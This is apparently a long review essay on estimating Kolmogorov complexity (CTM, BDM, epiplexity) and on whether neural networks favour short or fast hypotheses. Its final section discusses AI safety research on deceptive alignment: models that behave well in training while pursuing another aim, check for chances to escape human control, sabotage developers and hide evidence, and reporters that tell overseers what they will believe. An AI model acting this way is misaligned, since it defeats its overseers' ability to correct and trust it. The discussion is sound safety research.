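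The problem is much worse for the million-bit test strings. A million coin flips contain about 83,000 blocks of 12 bits. Each of the 4,096 possible blocks appears about 20 times, so the BDM estimate is roughly 4,096 × (35 + 4) bits.

| String (one million bits) | Rough K, in bits | File compressor | BDM with 12-bit blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | under 100 | about 1,000 | under 60 |
| Rule 30, centre column | 100 to 300 | 1,000,000 | about 160,000 |
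| Binary digits of pi | 200 to 500 | 1,000,000 | about 160,000 |
| Cryptographic generator, 128-bit seed | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,000,000 | about 160,000 |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 160,000 |

For the coin flips, BDM gives less than a fifth of the true value because it leaves out the order of the blocks, which would take about 980,000 bits to describe. The length of a compressor's output, unlike BDM's estimate, is an upper bound. Neither method distinguishes pi, Rule 30 or the cipher from coin flips.

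Cutting the string into overlapping blocks recovers some information about order, but counts most of the content several times. Larger blocks would help more, but the table cannot include them. Once every possible block has appeared, the CTM values contribute a fixed total, and further data change only the counts. Block entropy depends only on how often each block occurs, and Zenil and colleagues prove that the difference between it and BDM then grows at most logarithmically with the number of blocks. On large objects, BDM therefore adds little information to the block statistics it was meant to improve on.

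### Tests on pi, the Thue–Morse sequence and graphs

Zenil and colleagues tested the methods on objects that have short programs but may look random. They report that CTM gives stretches of pi a lower complexity than their entropy would suggest. This happens because some small machine prints the same few digits. The table cannot contain a program for pi, which would need a few hundred bits, while a five-state machine takes only about 45 bits to describe. If every block of digits is equally common in pi, any advantage must disappear on long stretches, where BDM is computed from the same blocks as for coin flips.

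The Thue–Morse sequence starts with 0 and repeatedly appends its own complement, giving 0, 01, 0110, 01101001 and so on. Its first 12 bits have a CTM value of 33.13, below the 12-bit maximum of 37.4 but well above the 26.99 of the alternating string. BDM can detect the regularity in longer stretches, but so can simpler methods. If the sequence is cut into 12-bit blocks, at most six different blocks appear, so counting the distinct blocks is enough to show that it isn't random.

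The graph tests compared each graph with its dual, and the two should have nearly equal K because a short program can compute one from the other. The dual of a graph drawn without crossing edges has a vertex for each region of the drawing and an edge wherever two regions touch. Across 113 graphs, the rank correlation between the BDM values of a graph and its dual was between 0.78 and 0.94, depending on the version of BDM. Compression gave lower correlations.

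The researchers also tested 193 cospectral graphs, which have the same eigenvalues (numbers computed from a graph's table of connections). The correlations were 0.93 to 0.94, and compression gave similar results. Cospectral graphs have the same number of vertices and edges, so any measure that grows with size would show some correlation. The result for duals is better evidence for BDM, though it concerns only whether related graphs get similar values, not whether those values are close to K.

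### Vitányi's objections and Zenil's replies

In *How Incomputable Is Kolmogorov Complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) says CTM is "only suggestive and cannot be proved correct". Some of his objections are about wording. For example, the CTM papers refer to "the" shortest program for a string, when several programs may be equally short. Zenil answers that the papers first fix an order in which to list the machines, so one of the shortest programs comes first. The estimates don't depend on this point.

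A more substantial complaint is that the papers call their reference machine universal without showing that it is optimal, meaning that it satisfies machine invariance. Vitányi's example of a universal machine that is not optimal, which resembles Bédard's unary machine, accepts a program only if it is written twice in a row, so the complexity of every string doubles. Zenil replies that people have to construct such machines on purpose. His group compared Turing machines, cellular automata and tag systems (a model of computation that repeatedly deletes symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end) and found similar rankings, even among strings of equal length. He acknowledges that it is still an open question whether every natural choice of machine is optimal.

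Vitányi's most serious objection concerns the constant in the coding theorem. The proof uses a decoding program that he says is much longer than 100 bits. CTM ignores this constant, but the complexities he discusses are below about 20 bits, so the error could be larger than the complexity being estimated. The published tables actually go up to nearly 40 bits, which is still well below 100.

Zenil replies that CTM was never claimed to control the constant, and that compressors have the same problem. He also points to the stability of the results. When Soler-Toscano and colleagues compared the four-state and five-state tables, no string's value changed by more than about 5 bits, and the rank correlation was 0.93. The constant may therefore distort the results less in practice than the proof allows. But the two tables use the same kind of machine, so their agreement is weak evidence about results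 from a very different kind.

Vitányi also found that one formula in the CTM papers gives the ith machine a weight proportional to 1/i. These weights add up to infinity, but the weights in a universal prior must add up to at most one. Zenil says the measure was designed as a table that researchers can keep updating, and was never meant to be identical to the prior. The frequencies in the five-state table are shares of the halting machines, so they add up to one, and the objection applies to the formula but not to that table.

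The two also disagree about compressors. Vitányi considers them adequate for "natural data" because he assumes such data contain mainly regularities that a good compressor finds, and no hidden constructions like pi. Zenil objects that this assumption excludes exactly the cases in which K differs from entropy. He points to the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which in 2020 listed about 332,000 sequences, many with simple rules but few repeats. Both positions are reasonable for different data. A compressor may do well on English text or DNA, but its failure to shrink a file is poor evidence that no simple rule produced it.

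Vitányi prefers methods with proven guarantees. One of these takes a string of n bits and computes a list of on the order of n^2 candidate programs, which must include one within a constant number of bits of the shortest. For a million bits, the list could have about 10^12 entries, and nobody can tell in general which one is the best. Related methods produce lists with the same guarantee in polynomial time. Another method restricts the possible data sources to a chosen class, so that the chance of an error of more than k bits falls exponentially as k grows. Zenil points out that the list method had not been put into practice and would need a new search for every string, whereas CTM does its lengthy computation once.

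### A test on a provably optimal machine

Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz (2024), in *An Additively Optimal Interpreter for Approximating Kolmogorov Prefix Complexity*, provided the kind of test needed to address the dispute. They designed a small programming language, IMP2, and proved that it satisfies machine invariance. They then went through all 2.2 trillion IMP2 programs of up to 40 bits, which took a desktop computer just over two days. About 3.8 million programs halted properly, and together they produced 145 different strings, including every string of up to 6 bits.

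The rank correlation between the CTM values from IMP2 and those from Turing machines was 0.85 over all these strings, but zero among strings of equal length. The overall correlation arose because both kinds of machine print short strings more often than long ones. IMP2 outputs numbers in binary and tends to print smaller numbers more often, which has little to do with the patterns that Turing machines print most often.

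The experiment is small, and a larger set of programs might give closer agreement. But it shows that a reasonable, optimal machine can rank 6-bit strings in a completely different order, so Zenil's evidence of stability does not extend to all sensible machines. It supports Vitányi on the point that matters most to users, which is that whether one short string is simpler than another of the same length may depend on the machine.

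The same experiment supports CTM in another respect. For each string, Leyva-Acosta and colleagues also recorded the length of the shortest IMP2 program they found. The rank correlation between this length and the CTM value was 0.99 overall and 0.92 among 6-bit strings. On a fixed machine, counting programs therefore ranks strings almost the same way as finding the shortest program, and counting also separates strings whose shortest programs are equally long.

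### A version that reuses code

BDM adds the full complexity of every distinct block, even if one block is just another with its 0s and 1s swapped. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) proposes BDM 2.0, which adds less for related blocks. It counts the full length of a few chosen programs, and for each of the others it counts the shortest description of how to get it from one of these.

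The savings can come from the programs as well as from their outputs. Elementary cellular automaton rules 90 and 91 differ in one of their eight bits, so turning a program for one into a program for the other takes very little information. But their patterns can look so different that a search for a simple relationship between the outputs would fail.

Sakabe and colleagues prove that the new value is at most the old one plus an overhead for matching blocks to programs, and that it is lower if the savings exceed this overhead. Finding the best set of programs is NP-hard in general, so practical versions will need approximations. The paper calls its construction "an operational roadmap rather than a completed implementation" and reports no measurements.

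BDM 2.0 still doesn't account for the order of the blocks, and it approaches block entropy on large objects. BDM is already far below K for a million coin flips, so a discount for related blocks would make the raw value even less accurate. The proof that BDM 2.0 is at least as close to K as the original applies only after adding the bits needed to rebuild the whole object from its blocks, including the bits that specify their order.

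### Which uses are sound

Compressors can reliably show that a long string is not random. If a million-bit file shrinks to half its size, it can be described by half a million bits plus the decompressor, whatever produced it. Compressors also work reasonably well for comparing long files of the same kind, such as genomes or texts, where the main regularities are repeats, but they cannot show that a string has no short program.

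CTM is useful for ranking short sequences that compressors cannot separate, provided that the researcher names the machine and compares strings of equal length. Zenil describes applying it to experiments in which ants appeared to take longer to communicate more complicated routes through a maze. The routes are only a few turns long, so a compressor gives no useful values, while CTM replaces the experimenters' intuition about which routes are complicated with a fixed ranking. If the ranking predicts the ants' behaviour, that is a reason to use it for this purpose, even if little about K can be inferred from it. Repeating the analysis with a table from a different kind of machine would show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of machine.

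Researchers have also used CTM's data to estimate logical depth. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* describes finding the smallest machine that prints a string and using its running time as the depth. Bennett rejected this simple definition as unstable, because a slightly larger machine may be much faster. The running time could still be useful for comparing short patterns in psychology, but it is weak evidence about depth in Bennett's sense.

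BDM is best treated as one statistic among several for comparing objects of the same size, such as graphs or small images. Researchers should check whether it predicts anything that block entropy does not. BDM values are not upper bounds on K, and using them as program lengths in a prior would be a mistake.

### Scoring language models

*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, applies these tools to artificial intelligence. It presents its test as a way to check claims about general intelligence and superintelligence without relying on human-written questions. The test uses algorithmic information theory to measure how well a model can find a compact rule behind some data and predict what comes next, on problems of increasing complexity. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) presents the test as a search for the most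 likely explanations. According to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, Zenil leads the research team, which tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and other leading language models.

The most trustworthy evidence such a test can produce is a short program, written by the model, that prints a long sequence it was shown. Anyone can run the program and measure its length, so no CTM table is needed to confirm that the model has compressed the data. Correctly predicting many further terms is also strong evidence that the model has found the rule.

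A failure is harder to interpret, especially on short sequences. Many small programs print the same 12 bits and then continue differently, and which continuation is simplest depends on the machine. A model's answer may be wrong on Zenil's Turing machines but right on IMP2. Any score that uses CTM or BDM to grade the difficulty of problems or the simplicity of answers depends on the machine in the same way. It would also favour a system that can look up answers in the CTM table over one that has to work them out.

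SuperARC scores can support comparisons between models on the same problems, and these comparisons are more convincing if the ranking stays the same when the reference machine changes. The scores do not measure distance from superintelligence on an absolute scale, because no computable test covers all short programs and finding rules in sequences is only one of the abilities people mean by intelligence. They also apply only to the versions tested, and language models have improved a great deal since King's College London announced the test in April 2025.

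## Do trained neural networks favour short hypotheses or fast ones?

Training a language model adjusts its weights until it predicts text well. Any good predictor can compress text by giving likely text short codes, so training looks like a search for short descriptions. But the trained network must also make each prediction with a limited amount of computation, which looks like a preference for fast hypotheses.

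### A fixed amount of work per prediction

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard estimate that a network with N parameters (adjustable weights) does about 2N arithmetic operations per token. A network with a billion parameters therefore does about two billion operations per token, whether the next token is easy or hard to predict.

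Even a short rule may be too slow to fit within this limit. Unless Rule 30 has a shortcut, for example, computing the millionth bit of its centre column takes about 10^12 cell updates, far too many for one pass of a billion-parameter network. A network a thousand times larger would still be poorly suited to the task, because each of the million rows depends on the one before, and a network with 100 layers can perform only about 100 steps in sequence.

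Writing out intermediate steps gives a network more computation time. Each token requires another pass through the network, and each pass can build on everything written so far. Writing 1,000 tokens therefore allows roughly 1,000 times as much arithmetic as a single pass, and a much longer chain of dependent steps. Adding layers, or applying the same layers repeatedly, also lengthens the chain.

The limit on computation in a single pass works like the time limit in K^t. It excludes slow rules completely, whereas Levin complexity (Kt) would add only a few dozen bits to their complexity. It does not determine which of the remaining rules training favours.

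A network can sometimes approximate a slow rule by storing regularities that save work. The rules of chess take a few hundred bytes, and a short program could find perfect play by searching every continuation, but the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the board. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, uses a network with tens of millions of parameters to evaluate a position in one pass. The network is much longer than the search program, but it approximates the result far faster. Its weights still have low K, because a short program could regenerate them by repeating the training, so K doesn't measure how much the network learned.

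### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity in January 2026 as a measure of what an observer with limited computation can learn from data. They describe data in two parts, a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data and a code for the actual data based on those probabilities. The program must be able to generate samples and compute probabilities within a time limit T. For a random source X, let P* be the program that minimises

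length(P) + average of log2(1/P(X))

The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and it measures the structure the observer can use. The time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the average number of bits needed to encode the data given P*, and it measures what still looks random to the observer.

Suppose only three programs can model a source that produces 10,000 bits.

| Program | Length, in bits | Bits for the data | Total | Steps |
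|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the data as coin flips | 50 | 10,000 | 10,050 | 10^4 |
| Uses a large set of patterns | 2,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 10^6 |
| Simulates the source | 300 | 4,000 | 4,300 | 10^12 |

With a limit of 10^5 steps, only the first program is fast enough, so the epiplexity is 50 bits. It rises to 2,000 bits at 10^7 steps and falls to 300 bits at 10^13. An observer with moderate computing time has to learn more than one with enough time to simulate the source.

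For a secure pseudorandom generator with a random seed, Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity is almost constant and time-bounded entropy is nearly as large as the output. A million bits from the cipher would therefore count as almost a million bits of randomness, although each output has a K^t below 2,000 when t is 10^8 steps. The difference comes from averaging over unknown seeds as well as from the time limit. If the source always used the same seed, a program could include that seed and predict every bit. Without a time limit, a program could try all the seeds, and only the 128 bits of the seed would count as random.

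It is harder to prove that any source has high epiplexity. If one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some sources grows at least in proportion to log n for n bits of data. But log n is only about 20 for a million bits, so the evidence for large amounts of learnable structure comes from experiments.

### Estimating structure from a training run

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among transformers. Storing every weight would greatly overstate what a network has learned, so they describe the training run that produced the weights. Their simpler estimate uses the loss, which is log2(1/p) bits when the network gave the correct token probability p:

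epiplexity ≈ sum over training tokens of (loss before training on the token − loss of the final network)

The estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss starts 2 bits per token above its final level and falls steadily to that level over a million tokens, the estimate is a million bits. For random data the loss never falls, and for very simple data it falls almost at once, so both give small estimates.

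Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. They also acknowledge that it relies on symmetry of information, which can fail under a time limit, so a program of the estimated length might take too long to rebuild the network.

The stricter method trains a student network on text sampled from a teacher network. Someone who has the student's current weights needs only enough extra bits to identify each sample, and that number is roughly how far the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. Together, these bits form an actual code for the student, with a known decoding time. The stricter method takes two to ten times as long to run as the simpler one. The simpler method usually gives estimates several times larger, but it ranks similar datasets in much the same way. *Compositional Objectives*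 (2026) notes that neither method gives a signal for each batch of data that takes little compute and could directly guide training.

The time limit covers both training the network and running it on the data. With a limit of 6 × 10^18 operations, English text had more epiplexity than chess games, and small images had the least. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was random to the networks. For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues derive a formula from published measurements of how loss falls with more data. For a trillion tokens of text and unlimited computing power, the formula gives about 90 billion bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes, and 2.7 trillion bits of randomness. Much shorter programs might model the same text by simulating the physical world, but no real observer could run them.

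The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with either the moves or the final board first. Putting the board first made the data harder to predict, since the network had to infer how the game reached that position, but it also gave higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the board-first network was much better than the moves-first one at judging which side was ahead, and about as good at chess puzzles. Higher epiplexity may therefore help with other tasks, but only if the structure a network learned is relevant to them.

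### The Rule 54 experiment

Cellular automata are a good test because their programs are tiny and their behaviour varies widely. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a 64-cell row 48 steps ahead. The networks soon learned Rule 15, whose patterns are periodic, but made no progress on Rule 30. On Rule 54, which produces moving structures that collide, they kept improving with more computation. Rule 54 had the highest measured epiplexity of the three.

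A second experiment tested whether less computation can force a network to learn more. The networks had to predict the result of 64 steps of Rule 54, again on 64 cells. Some networks predicted the final row directly. Others wrote out intermediate rows first, and Finzi and colleagues counted these rows towards both computing time and code length. They varied the number of layers from 1 to 32 and the number of rounds of writing from 1 to 16, and evaluated the networks on 100 million tokens of final rows, or about 1.6 million examples.

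With little computation, networks that predicted the final row directly gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as they got more computation. Beyond a certain threshold, the networks that wrote 16 rows, one for every four steps, suddenly did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Writing only 2, 4 or 8 rows gave no advantage, probably because each prediction still covered too many steps to make the extra writing worthwhile.

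Finzi and colleagues think the direct networks learned a growing collection of moving shapes and collision rules, while the step-by-step networks learned the automaton's short rule and applied it repeatedly. The change in description length fits this explanation but does not show which calculations the networks performed.

The threshold applies to these networks, not to all programs with the same time limit. An ordinary program can simulate all the test examples with about 6 × 10^9 cell updates. Even a one-layer network with 3,000 parameters, about the smallest trained, needs roughly 6 × 10^11 operations to process the same final rows. If the search had included ordinary programs, it would have selected the short simulator at every budget tested. The same is true of Rule 30 in the first experiment, where the networks' failure made an easily computed result look random. The experiments are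 good evidence about what transformers learn, but they give poor estimates of epiplexity, which is defined over all programs.

In a third experiment, networks saw a 32-cell row with up to five cells hidden and had to predict the result of four steps of Rule 30. The computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and epiplexity rose too. A program that generates the data only has to run the rule forwards, but a predictor must also work out what the hidden cells could have been.

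### Why a time limit makes sophistication collapse

Sophistication is the length of the part of a string's shortest description that captures its regularities. An appendix by Finzi and colleagues shows that adding a time limit is not enough to make it serve the same purpose. The obvious way to add one is to replace K with K^t in the definition.

In that case, the interpreter that gave pi and Rule 30 low sophistication works for every string. It runs any program for a fixed number of steps, and the shortest program that counts towards K^t always finishes within that limit. If the significance level is at least the interpreter's length, every string, structured or random, therefore has a sophistication below the same constant.

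Epiplexity avoids this result because its program must compute the probability of the data, not just print one string. Running the interpreter on random programs is an easy way to sample from the time-limited prior Q^t, but the probabilities under Q^t are hard to compute if one-way functions exist.

### Training for short descriptions

Finzi and colleagues hold the computing budget fixed and measure length. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, study whether a training objective could make transformers find the shortest description available. The objective is the number of bits needed to describe the weights plus the number needed to encode the correct answers given the network's predictions.

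They prove that, for suitable ways of describing the weights, the best total is within a constant of what the best program achieves under the same time and memory limits. The proof builds a transformer that simulates a Turing machine. Extra tokens before the input contain the program, more layers allow more steps, and more tokens allow more memory. As the limits grow, the total approaches the best that any program can achieve, apart from the constant.

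In this construction, all layers use the same weights, so extra layers add time without lengthening the description, and time is only a limit, as in K^t. If each layer has its own weights and the code encodes them all separately, the bound on description length grows in proportion to the number of steps allowed. A million steps could then add roughly a million bits, compared with 20 bits in Kt. So whether a measure of network size separates length from time depends heavily on whether the layers share weights.

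The theorem concerns the best possible network, which training may not find. Shaw and colleagues tested this on parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. They compared networks that started from random weights with one whose initial weights came from a hand-written program.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy outside the training range |
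|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction only | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Hand-written program | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-written solution scored clearly better on the objective. It was about 3,000 times shorter and still worked outside the training range, but training from random weights did not find it. A lack of computing time during a pass cannot explain this, because the hand-written solution also ran on a transformer. Training a smaller network also failed to find a short solution to an even simpler task, copying its input. So a training objective can favour short programs even when the usual training methods do not find them.

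### Are language models approximate Solomonoff predictors?

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) makes a stronger claim. Wan and Mei turn a language model into a set of programs that print a text x and continue it. Each program contains a compressed version of x, the number of steps needed to decode it and a random seed for the continuation. The model's weights are built into the universal machine, so they add nothing to the programs' lengths. Summing 2^-L over all these programs, where L is a program's length in bits, gives a computable prior, M̄(x).

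Their first theorem is that M̄(x) is at most M(x), the universal prior, and gets closer to it as the model's loss falls. The inequality holds because M includes these programs among many others. Better compression raises M̄, but M̄ can remain far below M. For the cipher's output, M is at least about 2^-2,000, while any fast predictor assigns roughly 2^-1,000,000 if the cipher is secure. The code also uses two extra bits per token, so M̄ falls further below M as the text gets longer.

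The second theorem states that the model's next-token probabilities approximate Solomonoff's predictions. Wan and Mei constructed M̄ from the language model, so after rescaling it gives nearly the same predictions as that model. The theorem does not show that those predictions are close to M's. Wan and Mei also found that examples on which a model was less confident were more useful in prompts for classifying text, but this does not test whether the model resembles M.

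The argument does not show whether language models favour short programs or fast ones. Every program in M̄ runs a language model, so its running time is modest. A billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^15 operations to process a million tokens, and dividing a program's weight by that number lowers the weight by only 51 bits. Almost the same argument would therefore show that language models approximate the speed prior S_Kt.

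*Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes a more general objection to such comparisons. Every predictor corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, so one can always say it prefers hypotheses that are simple by its own standard. A network's bias towards simple functions therefore does not show that it approximates Solomonoff's prior.

### Small networks combine length and time

Some evidence suggests that networks favour simple functions. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that an unusually large share of a wide network's possible weights produces functions that much narrower networks can also compute. They consider it open whether this preference extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training methods.

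A preference for small networks penalises both long descriptions and long computations. Small networks can represent small circuits, in which each logic gate does one operation per calculation. A circuit with a million gates therefore takes a long description and a million operations. A short program that repeats one instruction a million times also needs about a million gates when written as an ordinary circuit, because the circuit cannot reuse a gate. A learner that prefers small circuits would reject this program even though its K is tiny.

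*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping weights small during training, a common technique, already strongly favours algorithmically simple functions. It also cites a 2025 proof by Jacot that links the size of the weights to the size of a binary circuit. A short program with a long loop can need an enormous circuit, so both results can hold only if they apply to different kinds of network or measure the weights differently. To test whether a network favours short programs or small circuits, one could compare rules of equal program length that need different numbers of repeated steps.

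The amount of training data also affects which rule a network learns. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict that a network will adopt a more complex feature when its better predictions save more bits than the extra bits needed to describe it. If a feature takes 1,000 extra bits to describe and saves 0.01 bits per example, the savings exceed the extra description length after 100,000 examples. On partly artificial data, networks switched features in the same order as an optimal two-part compressor. This supports a description-length account of what they learned, but features that are simple to describe may also be quick to compute, so the result may not distinguish a preference for short hypotheses from a preference for fast ones.

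The evidence so far suggests that the architecture limits how long a network can compute, and that networks somewhat favour simple functions within that limit. It does not show that they generally favour the shortest program that runs within the limit.

### Work stored in the weights

Training also does in advance some of the work that prediction would otherwise require. To analyse this, Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind, in *From Grind to Grasp*, measures description length on one machine and counts the work done by a separate system. That system can start with stored information, such as trained weights or a table of chess endgames. The depth of a task is then the least work the system needs when its instructions are at most a few bits longer than the shortest description of an acceptable answer.

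Stored information can make a deep task shallow by supplying either answers or a better method. Rule 102, like Rule 90, only adds, and it has a similar shortcut. Simulating 1,024 steps to find one cell takes 524,800 updates, but the answer depends on just two starting cells, 1,024 places apart. A system that stores this shortcut only needs to scan the row and add two bits.

Longer instructions can also reduce the work a system has to do. Suppose it must find a hidden 40-bit string by testing every possibility, and the right one comes last. This takes 2^40 tests without a hint, but only 2^20 if the system is given the first 20 bits. Each extra bit halves the work, and Kt likewise counts one bit of program length the same as a doubling of running time. Sunehag uses the term "work-bounded complexity" for the shortest input that is sufficient within a given limit on work. If the system is a universal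 machine with no stored information, this is K^t for a single string.

Sunehag calls the work of obtaining useful stored information acquisition depth, and treats it as a separate quantity. By the usual estimate, training a billion-parameter network on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, as many as the trained network needs to process 60 billion tokens. Adapting an existing network to a new task can take much less work than training one from scratch, because the existing network already contains the results of earlier training.

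Whether a trained network counts as short or fast therefore depends on what the description includes. A description that lists the weights is long but runs fast. A program that retrains the network from the training code, random seed and data is usually much slower, but shorter if the data are few or easy to generate, as in AlphaZero's self-play. If the weights are already part of the system, as in Wan and Mei's construction, only the instructions for the current task count towards the length, and even a huge network can produce an answer from a short, fast description.

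## Can a speed penalty exclude deceptive models?

Some AI safety researchers have proposed penalizing computation time in training to avoid dangerous models that are deceptively aligned. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) discusses such models, which behave well in training only because doing so serves some other aim. A deceptively aligned model knows enough about its situation to expect that training would change it if it behaved badly, so it behaves well until it can safely pursue that aim.

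A deceptive model behaves like an honest one during training, so behavioural tests cannot distinguish them. Ajeya Cotra compares the problem to that of a child who inherits a large company and has to hire someone to run it. A candidate who plans to exploit the company will try to look just like one who wants to help. Hubinger therefore asks whether training would favour one kind of model over the other for reasons other than behaviour, such as the length of its description or the amount of computation it needs.

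### Short to describe, slower to run

Hubinger divides a model into knowledge of the world, a method of planning and a goal. Any capable model needs much the same knowledge and planning. An honest model's weights must also specify what its developers want, which may be complicated. A deceptive model can have a very simple goal, such as collecting gold coins in the long run, and can use its general knowledge to work out what the developers want.

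For each task, the deceptive model must take extra steps to reason from wanting gold coins to doing the task well for now, while an honest model can start on the task directly. Hubinger considers speed the one respect in which deceptive models clearly do worse.

An anonymous post, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), makes the comparison with three designs.

| Model | What it stores | What it works out for each task |
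|---|---|---|
| Honest | A close approximation of the intended goal | How to do the task |
| Simple deceptive | A very simple goal of its own | Why to play along, what the intended goal is, how to do the task |
| Fast deceptive | Both goals, and a test for having left training | Whether it is still in training, how to do the task |

The fast deceptive model is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so the honest one has the lower total penalty. The simple deceptive model is shorter than the honest one but slower. Which of them has the lower total penalty depends on whether storing a fact adds more to it than working the fact out again for every task. The post argues that storing usually adds less, because finding a fact by search means considering many wrong candidates too.

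The post suggests training a model with a very low limit on thinking time per action, then slowly raising it until the model performs well. The honest model should perform well first, because the simple deceptive one needs time for its extra reasoning as well as the task. The argument does not cover a model that picks up a bad goal early in training and later protects it.

### How much the extra reasoning costs

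In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists three kinds of extra reasoning for a deceptive model. It has to decide to play along and keep checking whether it could escape human control. It may also sabotage its developers' work, which requires hiding the evidence. Carlsmith expects the decision to be fairly easy, and the checking to be harder if developers set traps.

Carlsmith's rough calculation covers only a deceptive model's decision to behave as training rewards. If a network with 1,000 layers can take up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input, and the decision takes ten of them, it uses 0.1 per cent of the computation. A simpler goal might save only a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001 per cent, because the model already represents concepts such as honesty. Carlsmith concludes that the loss of speed probably outweighs the gain in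 simplicity, but that both could be too small to affect training.

Comparing the two percentages assumes that saving 1 per cent of the computation matters about as much as saving 1 per cent of the parameters. Levin complexity gives the opposite result, because adding 0.1 per cent to the running time raises Kt by only about 0.0014 bits, while a millionth of a trillion parameters is a million parameters, which would normally take at least a million bits to describe. Even doubling the running time adds only one bit to the penalty, so the formal speed priors S_Kt and S_Fast would do almost nothing to exclude deceptive models. A useful penalty would have to rise much more steeply with running time.

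Carlsmith's argument works better as a claim about performance. If the model needs every step to do the task well, time spent on scheming lowers its score, and training will tend to remove the scheming. But a model with steps to spare may be able to scheme without lowering its score.

Memory can also reduce the computation that deception requires. A model that keeps notes between tasks can decide once to behave as training rewards, then look up that conclusion later. Carlsmith points out that the stored conclusion takes up space, much as a more complicated goal would. Training might even turn the conclusion into a fixed habit and discard the goal that led to it.

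A limit on the maximum computation leaves spare capacity on easy tasks. Hubinger therefore considers penalizing the average amount, for example by rewarding a model for writing no more reasoning than each problem needs. This should discourage deceptive reasoning on easy tasks, but he expects that deceptive reasoning could survive on tasks that already need a lot of complex reasoning.

### Reporting what a model knows

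A time penalty also looked promising for getting a model to report what it knows. In the main example of *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief is going to fake the picture, the AI may know about the theft even though the video it predicts looks normal. Its developers train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using examples that people can judge correctly from the video.

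Two kinds of reporter would answer all the training questions correctly. A direct translator reads the answer from the AI's internal model of events. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer, so it is wrong whenever the video would fool that person.

The simulator seems to need more computation than the translator. Even for a single question, it has to draw the inferences a person would draw from the video, while the translator can look up what the AI has already computed. However, the translator's computation may grow with the size of the AI's model of the world. If that model has 10^13 variables, one answer could depend on very many of them, while the human model stays the same size.

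Christiano and colleagues thought a speed penalty might still favor the translator. Nobody can draw every correct inference, even from a human's model of the world, so a simulator has to keep computing to improve its answers. The translator can reuse the AI's inferences, and this advantage may grow as the AI becomes more capable.

The translator's advantage disappears if the training questions are too easy, because the simulator can answer them all with little computation. Very hard questions may not help either. If the answer depends on decoding an encrypted message, both reporters may fail. The translator must also beat every other possible reporter, including simulators that save time by skipping inferences that rarely matter. Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, considers this the main weakness of the argument. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a clever choice of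 training data could make the translator win.

In one variant of the proposal, a preference for quick answers can favour the wrong reporter. This variant penalises the reporter for waiting for the AI's later calculations, on the theory that the translator can answer as soon as the AI has worked out that a theft occurs, while the simulator needs the complete video. But suppose a thief fakes the camera's picture before stealing the diamond. Once the picture is fake, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict what people will believe can answer "safe" before the translator can answer.

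### Lookup tables, circuits and programs

A strong enough time penalty selects a lookup table that stores the training answers and is useless for new questions. Less extreme shortcuts can fail too. Hubinger imagines training a model on balls that bounce around a box and mostly hit their neighbours. With 1,000 balls, checking every pair takes 499,500 comparisons per step, while checking six neighbours for each ball takes about 3,000. A time penalty favours the local check, which fails once the balls start to mix.

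More varied training data would help, and so would a penalty on length. But a length penalty brings back the original difficulty, since the honest model or the direct translator may be much longer than its rival. Whoever trains the model would then have to balance length against time without knowing which model is honest.

The result also depends on what the penalty counts. A table with an answer for every possible 30-bit input needs about a billion switches when built as a circuit, but a signal passes through only about 30 of them in sequence.

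| Penalty | Large lookup table | Scheming done in parallel with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Program running time | Cheap if the machine can jump to the right entry | Costs extra steps on a machine that does one thing at a time |
| Circuit size (number of gates) | Expensive | Costs extra gates |
| Circuit depth (longest chain of gates) | Cheap | Free, unless it takes longer than the task |

Circuit size penalizes both problems because, like a preference for small networks, it counts length as well as computation, so nobody has to choose how to weigh the two. Hubinger sees no particular reason to expect this built-in balance to exclude deception, but no clear reason to think it couldn't. A commenter on his essay suggests also penalizing the length of the wires, as on a physical chip, which would make giant tables slow.

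### A fast search can choose a slow program

A trained model may itself solve problems by searching for a suitable algorithm. Hubinger argues that a time penalty on such a model would favour a fast search, and that a fast search tends to find algorithms that are simple rather than fast.

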